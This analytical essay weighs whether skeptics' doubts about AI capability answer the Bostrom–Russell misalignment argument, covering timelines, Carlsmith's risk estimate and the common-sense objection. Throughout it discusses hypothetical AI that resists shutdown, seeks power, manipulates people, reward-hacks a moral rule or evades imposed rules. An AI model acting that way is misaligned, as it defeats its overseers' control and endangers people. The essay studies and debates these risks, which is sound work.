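# Whether doubts about AI capability answer arguments about AI misalignment

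## What the skeptics doubted and what the misalignment argument claims

Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of ends that its designers or users did not intend. Since the mid-2010s, a number of philosophers and computer scientists have argued that misalignment in a sufficiently capable system could be a catastrophe, possibly one that humanity would not survive. Capability here means what a system is able to do, whatever its aims. Several popular books of 2018 and 2019 presented AI as much more limited. Their authors argued that the systems of the time did well at narrow tasks but failed when circumstances changed slightly, and that they lacked common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects, people and purposes that lets a person see what a situation or request calls for. Some of these authors, and some of the reviewers and publishers who described their books, concluded that people therefore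 had little reason to fear misaligned machines. The misalignment argument makes several claims, and whether this conclusion follows depends on which of them the doubts about capability count against.

### The warnings

The warning reached a wide public through *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines that would far exceed people in general intelligence. He retold his best-known example in *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, an interview with his publisher, Oxford University Press. Suppose a superintelligent agent has the goal that as many paperclips as possible exist, and is powerful enough to achieve it. It might eliminate humans because they could switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips. It might also use the atoms in their bodies as material.

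Bostrom uses the example because it contains no malice. He holds that most final goals would lead to the destruction of humanity if an agent were capable enough to achieve them fully, because even goals with nothing evil in them lead to subgoals that people could not survive. The underlying claim, called instrumental convergence, is that very different final goals give an agent reasons to pursue the same subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown. Bostrom pairs this with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal.

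The paperclip example is deliberately silly. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book, gives a less silly one, in which a machine's final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While the machine is weak, it can do this only in roughly the intended way, by answering questions helpfully, having a delightful personality and earning money. As it improves, the sponsor grows more pleased. Eventually it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully and more reliably. The goal was misspecified from the start, meaning that the objective given to the system differed from what the people who gave it wanted, but nobody could see this from the machine's behavior while it was weak. A milder and more familiar related problem is reward hacking, also called specification gaming, in which a system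 scores well on the stated measure of success in a way that defeats the measure's purpose.

In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019), co-author of a leading AI textbook, traces the problem to how his field defines success. On the standard definition, a machine is intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. A more intelligent machine is therefore better at achieving whatever objective someone gave it, good or bad. Russell's present-day example is the software that selects content on social media. Its designers typically aim for the highest rate of clicks, presumably imagining that it would show people what they like. Russell argues that the software does better by changing people, because users with more extreme views click more predictably. Whether this has happened is open to dispute. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, though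 otherwise enthusiastic about the book, pointed to studies that found no such radicalizing effect. Russell's list of political consequences depends on whether those studies are right, but the mechanism he describes does not.

Neither Russell nor Bostrom claimed that the machines of his day were impressive in general. Russell said that rapid progress did not mean machines were about to overtake us. Several breakthroughs had to come first, and he thought success quite unlikely within the next few years. Bostrom told his publisher that existing AI was mostly specialized and lacked general intelligence, and that nobody knew when superintelligence would arrive. In a survey he helped conduct, AI experts had given even odds of human-level machines by mid-century. So the people who warned about AI did not disagree much with those who dismissed the warning about how good AI was in 2019.

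### Brittleness

Two skeptical books from 2019 matter most here. Gary Marcus, a scientist and entrepreneur, wrote *Rebooting AI* with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who works on commonsense reasoning. Melanie Mitchell, then a computer scientist at Portland State University, wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. Both books argue that AI systems are brittle, meaning that they tend to work on familiar cases and fail on slightly different ones. Mitchell adds that it is often hard to predict when a system will fail this way, in a passage that readers have posted to Goodreads' *Artificial Intelligence Quotes*.

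In one of her examples, retold in The Christian Science Monitor's *Fears about robot overlords are (perhaps) premature*, a graduate student trained a network to sort photographs by whether they contained an animal. The network seemed to have learned the task, but the student found that it had learned to detect blur, because the nature photographs in the training set typically showed an animal in sharp focus against a blurred background. It would still look competent on similar photographs, but it would presumably miss a lizard on a sharply focused wall and classify a soft-focus picture of a tulip as containing an animal.

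Mitchell tells this as a story about weakness, and it is one, because the network could not recognize animals. But the network also became good at the wrong thing while appearing to do the right one. She writes that where the data contain irrelevant statistical associations, the machine will "happily learn those instead of what you wanted it to learn". That is close to what happened to Bostrom's sponsor. The nearest technical term is goal misgeneralization, which means competently pursuing, in a new setting, a wrong goal that had matched the right one during training. The parallel covers only how a system acquires the wrong target, since a blur detector does not pursue anything in any meaningful sense and cannot act on the world. Still, ordinary training produced the wrong target here, and explaining it requires no exotic assumptions about superintelligence. Mitchell's book even quotes the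 mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 advice to be quite sure that the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really desire.

### The argument in premises

Russell's shortest version of the worry, in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, is that AI may become incredibly good at achieving something other than what we want. Spelled out, the argument that he and Bostrom share runs roughly like this:

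1. People may at some point build AI systems much more capable than themselves.
2. The objective of such a system may differ from what people want.
3. The system would pursue its objective effectively.
4. People might be unable to correct it or switch it off in time.

The conclusion is that there is a serious risk of disaster. It comes with no date and no claim of certainty.

A doubt about capability directly challenges premise 1. Anyone who accepts premise 1 has already accepted most of premise 3, because premise 3 concerns the systems that premise 1 describes, and Russell defines a very capable system as one that tends to achieve its objectives. A system that fails whenever the lighting changes will not carry out a plan against determined opposition, but it is not the kind of system that premise 3 concerns.

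The weakness of present systems, however, does not count against premise 2, because it does not make a stronger system any less likely to have the wrong objective. If anything, the blurred-background classifier is slight evidence for the premise.

Premise 4 is partly about capability, because a weak system is usually easy to stop. But Bostrom and Davis both noticed that people can lose the ability to correct a machine by coming to depend on it. Bostrom asked where one would find the off-switch to the entire Internet, which has no will of its own. Davis, interviewed in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019), thought it not very difficult to design an AI that people can turn off, but acknowledged that a system in charge of the power grid would be different if the grid could not run without it.

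The same point in terms of probability, where each factor after the first assumes the ones before it:

P(disaster by this route) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3)

Evidence that present systems are weak lowers the first factor, at least for the near future. The other factors all assume a capable system. To lower them, a skeptic needs a claim about what capable machines would be like, which a list of weak machines' failures does not provide.

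### Four conclusions from weak capability

Skeptics have drawn at least four different conclusions from the weakness of AI, and these are easy to confuse.

- Dangerous AI is not coming soon. This is a claim about timelines, a timeline being an estimate of when AI will reach a given level of capability. It postpones premise 1 and leaves the rest of the argument standing.
- Dangerous AI will never come. This denies premise 1 outright. If it is true, the argument is finished, but no list of current failures could establish it.
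- Competence and bad goals cannot go together. Today's machines lack common sense. A machine able enough to be dangerous would have to possess it, would therefore understand what people want, and so would not cause disaster by mistake. This is the common-sense argument. It grants premise 1 for the sake of discussion and attacks premise 2.
- Weak AI is the more urgent problem. This denies none of the premises. It is a judgment about where attention should go first.

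The fear of misalignment would be mistaken if dangerous AI were never going to come, or if competence ruled out bad goals. Someone could accept the other two claims and still think the fear is entirely correct.

Bostrom had anticipated something like the judgment about urgency. In the 2014 excerpt he imagines a driverless truck crashing into oncoming traffic and a military drone firing on civilians. The public calls for systems with more common sense, engineers provide them, accidents fall, and everyone learns that smarter AI is safer AI. He replies that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". So he could accept everything the skeptics reported about clumsy machines, including the remedy of more common sense. But the story assumes that the machine's goal was wrong from the start, which is premise 2 again, so it isn't evidence that such a turning point exists.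 Awkwardly, good behavior by weak systems can also provide almost no evidence against it.

All four conclusions appear in published catalogs of these objections. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, sorts about three dozen objections into six groups: priorities, technical, AI safety, ethical, biased and miscellaneous. The priorities group includes "Too Far" and "Short Term AI Concerns over AGI Safety". ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) The technical group includes "Superintelligence is Impossible" and the common-sense argument, which is labeled "If AI is as Capable as You Say, it Will not Make Dumb Mistakes". The catalog is useful for its coverage but is not neutral, since Yampolskiy likens some skeptics to deniers of climate change and looks for ways to reduce their skepticism.

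Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) go further in that direction in a longer survey, *AI Risk Skepticism*. They classify objections by the "type of mistaken thinking involved", with headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion", which assumes that an objection is wrong before examining it. They do draw one helpful distinction, between denialists, who dismiss the danger altogether, and skeptics, who accept that AI could do harm but doubt how much. Mitchell, Marcus and Davis are all skeptics by that definition.

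### Who drew which conclusion

Mitchell drew two of the four. Her closing message, which Kassan, in *Ten Years Away*, quotes at length, is that AI is far from general intelligence and that she does not believe superintelligence is "anywhere on the horizon". That is a claim about timing. In the passage on Goodreads she puts superintelligence far down any ranking of near-term worries and writes that "the opposite of superintelligence is the real problem", meaning that people will give brittle systems too much autonomy. That is a claim about urgency, and the words "near-term" limit it. In neither place does she argue that a highly capable machine would have good aims. (An op-ed is another matter: there Mitchell (2019) wrote that speculation about such machines would remain science fiction without more insight into intelligence, and took issue with the misalignment argument itself.)

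She also did not say "never". She wrote that no one knows whether machines without humanlike understanding must always be brittle, and she counted herself among the researchers trying to give computers common sense. The "never" comes from her reviewer; the full title of Kassan's review continues from "Ten Years Away" to "and Always Will Be". The reassurance that we will not soon have to bow down to computer overlords also comes from a reviewer, in The Christian Science Monitor.

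Penguin Random House's description of *Rebooting AI*, by Marcus and Davis, promises that if we are wise we will not need to worry about "machine overlords". McLaughlin's short notice, also titled *Rebooting AI*, reports their view that superintelligence is far away and that machines with a grasp of time, space and causality could follow a general instruction not to injure people. In a sentence from the book's eighth chapter, reproduced in PrometheusRoot's *Rebooting AI*, Marcus and Davis write that their biggest fear is that "our aspirations for AI will exceed our grasp", not that machines will obliterate us or turn us into paperclips. That sentence ranks their fears, but by itself it does not refute the misalignment argument.

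The claim that dangerous AI will never come had serious backers elsewhere. Slate Star Codex quotes Russell's complaint about a report from AI100, a long-running study of the field, which said that superhuman robots were not "on the horizon or probably even possible". Russell found no argument for this in the report, and wondered what evidence could show that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. His question is fair, but the skeptics who wrote books in 2019 did not need to answer it, because they wanted better AI and were proposing ways to build it.

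The remaining argument is about common sense, and Davis states it most clearly. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, Davis (2014) had already disputed that ethical behavior is especially hard to build into a machine. In the AI Impacts interview, a month before *Rebooting AI* appeared, he said that he and Marcus argue in the book that any intelligence comparable to a human's will need common sense. Once it has that, he said, it will realize that "there's no point in turning the world into paperclips". He thought designers would still have to put in moral rules, which he considered doable, and he accepted that someone could build an intelligent machine that was very dangerous.

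Davis also said he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within fifty years, and he saw less than a one in a hundred chance that autonomous AI would be one of our major problems within two hundred years. He thought incompetent design and malicious users were far more pressing problems.

Davis gave no estimate of the chance that human-level AI would arrive within two centuries. If that chance is one in two, his last figure implies a chance of less than one in fifty that autonomous AI would become a major problem once human-level AI existed. If the chance of arrival is only one in ten, the implied chance is still below one in ten. So unless he thought human-level AI very unlikely even by the 2200s, most of his confidence has to come from beliefs that the brittleness of AI in 2019 does not bear on: that capable machines would have common sense, that people could switch them off, and that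 intelligence does not confer unlimited power. On the last point, he noted that Neolithic villagers could still kill a genius from 2019 who was set down in their village.

Davis said evidence could change his mind. Startling progress on machine understanding would change his timeline and make the safety problem harder. He would also reconsider if certain types of AI system turned out to have an inherent tendency toward malevolence or toward purposes of their own, which he called "wildly unlikely, but it's not unimaginable".

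## The view that dangerous AI is too distant to worry about

Davis would have been surprised to see human-level AI within fifty years, but some of his colleagues expected it to take much longer. Andrew Ng, who had worked on AI at Stanford and Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu, talked about hundreds of years, maybe thousands. In a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought either might become a serious problem one day, but he saw no productive way to work on it yet.

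Ng had some evidence that dangerous AI was far off. By then, translation systems had processed nearly all the text that exists in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. They still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms.

### The case for waiting

The claim that dangerous AI is far off is the weaker half of Ng's argument. A problem can be centuries away and still be worth working on today, as long as the work will still be useful when the problem arrives. Overpopulation on Mars is a good example for Ng because nobody in 2015 could have done much about it without knowing where the settlements would be or how people would live in them.

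Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning then at Facebook, made the same point about AI in a 2019 argument with Russell and others, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Most of the exchange was about whether a machine would resist being switched off, but LeCun also said that until somebody had at least a hint of a design, with a visible path to autonomous systems of non-trivial intelligence, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". Mitchell wrote in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* that generally intelligent AI would take "many decades, if not centuries", and that speculation about aligning it could not yet serve as a basis for policy.

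Worrying early about dangerous AI also draws attention away from other problems. Ng thought job losses were the bigger worry and complained that hype about evil AI served to whitewash them (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). In *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, a review of Russell's book, Dihal (2020) objected that too many people were writing about superintelligence when algorithmic injustice was more pressing.

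Together these points make a respectable argument, and it doesn't require anyone to deny that a capable machine could have the wrong objective. Suppose the danger is a century away. A researcher in 2019 has to guess what the dangerous systems will look like, and will mostly guess wrong, while a researcher in 2100 can experiment on systems close to the dangerous ones. If an hour of work in 2100 is worth a hundred hours in 2019, then the earlier researcher should probably work on one of the many other problems available.

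In practice the two sides were fairly close on how much effort to devote to superintelligence. Dihal was content for "a few" brilliant people to think about it. She reports that Russell ended his chapter on the debate by quoting the blogger Scott Alexander's proposal to get "a couple of bright people" started on preliminary aspects of the problem. Russell also accepted that too much attention to superintelligence could leave other threats from AI understudied.

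### When to start

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell replied to Ng that the right time to start worrying about a problem depends on both when it will occur and how long a solution will take to prepare. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, people would start work at once rather than wait until 2068, because nobody could say in advance how long the work would take.

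Russell also thought Mars was the wrong comparison, because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, while people are already putting huge resources into making AI more capable. He thought a better comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe, drink or eat there. This is a fair correction, but it doesn't answer LeCun. Engineers know what people need to breathe and have some idea of what deflecting an asteroid would involve, but LeCun's complaint was that nobody had comparable knowledge about a superintelligent machine.

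Russell's point amounts to a simple rule:

latest start = arrival date − preparation time

If dangerous AI will arrive in 2060 and the safety work will take 25 years, the work must begin by 2035. If the work will take 50 years, it should have begun in 2010. Even someone who is certain about 2060 can't tell whether there is time to wait without knowing how long the work will take.

Nobody is certain when dangerous AI will arrive or how long preparation will take, and this uncertainty matters more than one might expect. In an example with invented numbers, a planner in 2020 gives a 20% chance to arrival in 2040, 50% to 2070 and 30% to 2120. She thinks preparation is equally likely to take 10 years or 40, whichever arrival date is right.

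| Arrival | Preparation | Latest start | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 40 years | 2000 | 10% |
| 2040 | 10 years | 2030 | 10% |
| 2070 | 40 years | 2030 | 25% |
| 2070 | 10 years | 2060 | 25% |
| 2120 | 40 years | 2080 | 15% |
| 2120 | 10 years | 2110 | 15% |

On average, she expects arrival in 2079 and 25 years of preparation, so applying the rule to those averages gives a start date of 2054. But in 45% of cases, 2054 would already be too late. The averages mislead because all the harm comes from early arrivals and slow solutions, and having time to spare in the table's other cases doesn't offset it.

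The same table also gives the other side some support. Starting in 2030 is too late in 10% of cases, the same as starting in 2020, so she loses nothing by spending those ten years on other things. Waiting one more year, until 2031, raises the chance of being too late from 10% to 45%. In general, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it saves more than the added chance of being late multiplied by the loss from being late. This explains the argument, which Mitchell attributes to Bostrom and Russell, that even a small probability of superintelligence in the foreseeable future justifies preparing now. If the loss is human extinction, a very small added chance can outweigh the savings. Two people who agree about the dates can therefore disagree about when to start if they estimate the savings or the loss differently.

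LeCun's point complicates the rule, which assumes that preparation can begin at any time. If useful work can't begin until somebody has a design, the gap between the first design and the danger has to be at least as long as the preparation. If the design appears 10 years before the danger and the work takes 25, people will be 15 years short whatever they did beforehand. So LeCun's point is a good reason not to work on the problem early, but it isn't reassuring. It is also probably too strong, since some of the work doesn't depend on the details of a design. Yoshua Bengio, another deep-learning pioneer in the exchange, agreed that such machines would not exist tomorrow but said it was not too early to start thinking.

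### How a timeline doubt enters a risk estimate

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) breaks a version of the misalignment argument into six claims about what will happen by 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The report concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand the world well enough to see how gaining power over people would affect those plans. The last column below shows Carlsmith's numbers with the probability of capable AI by 2070 halved.

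| Claim, assuming the ones above it | Carlsmith | First claim halved |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 32.5% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% |
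| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | **2.6%** |

Carlsmith rounds his total to 5%. Halving his first number, the probability that such systems become feasible by 2070, halves the total but leaves the 40% for the difficulty of alignment unchanged. The probabilities of the last five claims multiply to 7.9%, which is the risk he implies if such systems do become feasible by then, and doubts about timing don't change that figure.

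A later arrival could indirectly bring the 40% down by giving people more time to learn how to control what systems aim at. Carlsmith mentions that fifty years is a long time to make progress on this. But that progress depends on people working on the problem, so someone who recommends doing nothing for the first thirty years can't assume the full benefit of that time.

Carlsmith asks readers not to give these numbers much weight. Using low and high values for each claim, he got totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. By May 2022 he had raised it to over 10%. His evidence about timing was also weak. Experts surveyed in 2017 gave median chances of more than 30% or more than 50%, depending on the wording, that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066. They gave 3% or 10% when asked about the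 full automation of labor by the same year. He concluded that the forecasts deserved little weight, but also that a probability below about 10% for capable AI by 2070 would be "weirdly confident".

A doubt about timing can be strong enough to settle what to do without amounting to "never". The decision depends on the chance that dangerous AI arrives before preparation begun later could be finished. If preparation takes 40 years and people could reconsider in 10, the relevant chance is that of arrival within the next 50 years. If that chance is one in a thousand, and the remaining claims have the probabilities Carlsmith gives them, the risk that depends on starting now is at most about one in 13,000. Some people would still pay to reduce a risk of that size when everyone's life is at stake. But if the chance of arrival in that period is small enough, even someone who accepts every other premise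 should work on something else.

A probability that low requires a lot of confidence that dangerous AI is far off. A best guess of several centuries isn't enough, because what matters most is the chance that it arrives much sooner. Ng said "maybe hundreds of years from now, maybe thousands of years from now", and added that he didn't know. If not knowing means treating every year of the next 500 as equally likely, the chance of arrival within 50 years is 10%, which is a hundred times too large for the calculation above.

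### The record to December 2026

Seven years is short compared with "many decades", but AI advanced a lot in that time. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checkers. Alpöge still guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting, and he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news'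 *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

A skeptic could reply that mathematics, like chess, is a narrow domain in which a machine can check whether it has succeeded. The length of the tasks that AI agents can finish is better evidence of general ability, though it partly shares this problem. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, records how long people take to complete a large set of tasks, then measures how long a task the models can manage. Its latest results appeared in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*), and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, a rate that amounts to tenfold growth in a year.

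In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The task lengths were much less certain, because a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore more reliable than the "week" figure.

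The models did worse on work that calls for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind much of the progress in code and mathematics, is hard to apply where nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good.

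There is a similar gap between benchmarks and ordinary work. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks of up to a few days under human direction, with people still setting priorities and judging the results. Yet in November, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported, from OpenAI's own figures, that agents completed only 46% of delegated research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the task lengths that agents complete inside companies with lengths extrapolated from METR's benchmark. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times what OpenAI found internally and 41 times what Google found. A benchmark result of "a week" therefore does not mean that an agent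 can be left to work alone for a week as an employee could.

The most aggressive forecast of the autumn came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027". In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They roughly mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

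METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) influenced them most. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Readers can't fully check the estimate because, as METR discloses, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

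Lifland and colleagues then ran several extrapolations. Continuing the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating how much researchers say AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. The group's full model, fitted to their reading of METR's estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, gave February 2027. But less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of that model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed. A forecast that moves this far because of one partly redacted report could move back, and it is much weaker evidence than a computer-checked proof.

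Mitchell's 2019 forecast has not strictly failed, because it was about general intelligence, and given the poor results on judgment, one can still say that it hasn't arrived. But "many decades" would now be a sensible central estimate only if progress stalled abruptly, and "centuries" looks very hard to defend. Russell, who thought in 2019 that success within a few years was quite unlikely, did not predict this pace either.

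LeCun's objection has held up less well than the predicted dates. Researchers can now run experiments on autonomous systems of non-trivial intelligence, which they once could only imagine. That removes the best reason for waiting, whether superhuman AI is two years away or thirty.

If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, even a five-year preparation program needed to start by 2022. They think companies are not on track to align such a system, and they call for a pause. A pause makes sense under Russell's rule, because once the latest start date has passed, people can only prepare faster or delay the system's arrival.

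None of this proves the misalignment argument. If capable AI were now certain, Carlsmith's first number would rise from 65% to 100%, and his total from 5.1% to 7.9%. Being wrong about dates can add no more than that if his other estimates stay the same, though somebody might reasonably raise those too because less time remains to prepare. A reader who in 2019 put the combined probability of the last five claims at one in a thousand can concede everything about timing and still put the risk at one in a thousand. Davis, whose confidence rested mostly on other beliefs, could likewise give up his fifty-year estimate and remain fairly unworried.

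## The view that a capable machine would understand what people want

Davis could stay unworried despite fast progress because his main argument is consistent with it. He and Marcus held that a machine would need common sense to do the damage Bostrom described, and that a machine with common sense would not do it by mistake. Davis told AI Impacts that he and Marcus had "pretty much convergent" opinions, which they had set out in a chapter called "Trust".

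Marcus argued for this view in a 2019 interview with Big Think, a site that publishes short talks. In his telling of the paperclip story, the machine runs out of metal and goes after people for the small amount in their bodies. He argued that a machine smart enough to want that metal and to chase people down for it would already have "a lot of common sense, a lot of understanding of the world". He thought people could prevent the disaster by adding a basic law against harming humans, like the one Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots in the 1940s. He didn't expect machines to become resourceful enough even to contemplate such a plan until engineers had built in the common sense and some basic values.

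In his 2014 review of Bostrom's book, Davis made the same argument, using persuasion instead of hunting. Bostrom credits a superintelligence with "social manipulation superpowers". Davis replies that a master manipulator needs a good understanding of what people consider moral, because a machine that seemed completely amoral would be very bad at persuading people. He sees some truth in the idea, central to *The Lord of the Rings* and *Harry Potter*, that failing to understand other people's moral standards is a strategic weakness. If the machine can understand human morality, he finds it hard to see why getting it to follow that morality would be technically difficult.

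In an essay on mistaken predictions about AI, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) made the related claim that a program smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals people had set for it would understand how it was causing problems for those people. He was answering an unnamed writer who imagined a machine that invented incredible technologies to turn the reachable universe into paperclips but still made decisions that were "just plain dumb". Brooks said that no such program could exist in any version of the real world. He did accept a mild form of misaligned values, such as when someone buys an airline ticket and advertisements for flights to the same city keep appearing on websites they visit. He blamed this on a badly designed measure of success in a system that isn't very clever.

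Brooks's claim is only about understanding, and Russell answered that the machine might be well aware of the problems and still not count them as problems. *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, an earlier essay by Brooks on Robohub, lists an understanding of human goals and motivations among the things a malevolent machine would need. So on his own account, a machine could understand people and wish them harm. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a claim similar to Brooks's in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, where he dismissed as absurd the idea of an AI "so brilliant" and yet "so imbecilic".

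### Three premises

With the missing steps filled in, the common-sense argument looks like this:

- A system competent enough to cause a disaster needs broad common sense.
- Common sense includes knowing what people want.
- A system that knows what people want will act on that knowledge, or people can easily make it do so.

It follows that a system competent enough to cause a disaster would not cause one through misunderstanding. This conclusion applies only to accidents, and Davis accepts that somebody might, through folly or malice, build an amoral superintelligence that nobody else can switch off.

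The first premise is more plausible for some disasters than for others. A machine that hunts people would have to predict that they will run, lock their doors and call the army. A machine that designs a virus or breaks into a bank's computers could succeed with much less knowledge of how people live. Events in late 2026 also count slightly against the premise. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in the same month that METR reported that the evaluations AI models had designed for it were useless. This shows that AI can develop extraordinary skill in one area well before good judgment in another. It doesn't show that a dangerous system could lack common sense, because proving a theorem harms nobody.

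Both sides largely accept the second premise, and Marcus's example shows why. A machine that hunts people well enough to predict that they will hide has the information it needs to know that they don't want to be caught.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, which has two versions. In the engineering version, the machine's understanding makes it easy for people to give it a safe instruction. In the integration version, people don't need to give that instruction, because the machine develops good values as it becomes more intelligent.

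### A rule that the machine can interpret

Marcus and Davis both hold the engineering version, which answers a real difficulty that Bostrom raised. He had argued that a programmer who wants a machine to pursue happiness must define the word, and that the definition must ultimately be written as operations on individual memory registers. Davis thought this sounded like the 1960s arguments against machine intelligence in general. Bostrom illustrates the difficulty with computer vision, but vision is a central problem of AI, and his scenario assumes that somebody has solved it. If a machine can learn what a chair is without such a definition, it can presumably learn what cruelty is too. Davis considered understanding ordinary human ethics one of the easier problems facing AI.

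He proposes making a list of admirable people who are now dead. The machine knows all about them from their biographies, and its designers tell it, "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." The people have to be dead because, if they were alive, Bostrom would predict that the machine would manipulate their preferences.

On a natural reading, "mostly" means more than half of the list. The machine then has this problem to solve:

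choose the action *a* that maximizes G(*a*), subject to D(*a*) ≤ ½

Here G(*a*) is how well the action serves whatever goal the machine has, and D(*a*) is the share of people on the list who would have seriously disapproved. Suppose the goal is still to make as many paperclips as possible, and the list has twenty names, including Florence Nightingale and Frederick Douglass. Buying steel might offend one or two of them, so D is at most 0.1 and the machine may go ahead. Melting down hospital beds would appall all twenty, so D is 1 and the machine must find another plan. The rule also forbids Bostrom's electrodes in the sponsor's brain, even if its authors never thought of them. The goal is as badly specified as before, but the machine's own understanding now limits what it may do to pursue that goal.

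Davis argues that the rule resembles one of the ways people acquire a moral sense, is fairly solidly grounded and so unlikely to lead somewhere bizarre, and is easy to explain. He claims only that a machine that followed it would not exterminate or enslave us, and does not offer it as a contribution to moral philosophy or a guide to everyday decisions. He admits that nobody could implement it until somebody builds an AI with very powerful understanding, but says the same is true of all Bostrom's solutions.

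This narrower scope makes the rule better than Marcus's law against harm. People disagree about whether drugs, junk food and abortion are harmful, so a machine told to avoid all harm would have to take sides constantly. Davis's rule forbids only what most of a group would seriously disapprove of. The group would surely disapprove of extermination, but less certainly of enslavement. Davis says he would feel safer with a machine guided by the morality of 2014, "or for that matter by 1700 morality", than with one that worked out morality for itself and might decide, like the king of Brobdingnag in *Gulliver's Travels*, that humans are vermin. But many admired people in 1700 accepted slavery, so how well the rule protects people depends on who is on the list.

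A harder problem is that nobody can check the machine's answers with the dead. Its prediction of what Nightingale would have thought of a plan to alter every mosquito's genes depends on how much genetics it imagines her learning, and from whom. Small errors also matter more when a machine searches for the most productive plan its moral rule allows. Suppose it wrongly approves only one monstrous plan in a million. If it considers ten million monstrous plans, about ten will pass, and if those make more paperclips than any decent plan, it will choose one of them. This is reward hacking with a moral rule as the measure. A machine that searched less hard would rarely find the wrongly approved plans, so the objection counts most against the kind of relentless maximizer Bostrom had in mind.

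Davis proposed other safeguards besides the rule. He wanted conventional, well-understood programs to run the power grid and control nuclear bombs. He thought no program should operate as if it could use the world's resources without limit. He also wanted any robot that might tend toward self-preservation to contain a device it could not reach, which would cut the power or set off a small grenade on a signal. He did not object in principle to rules that would halt AI research far short of human intelligence, though he saw no need for them in the foreseeable future.

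The engineering version also requires designers to give the instruction after the machine can understand it and before the machine is powerful enough to ignore it. Marcus says events will happen in that order but gives no reason. In Bostrom's story of the sponsor, designers set the goal while the machine is still weak and understands little. If training has already given a machine other aims by the time it can interpret Davis's rule, those aims may give it reasons to evade the rule.

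### Values that develop with intelligence

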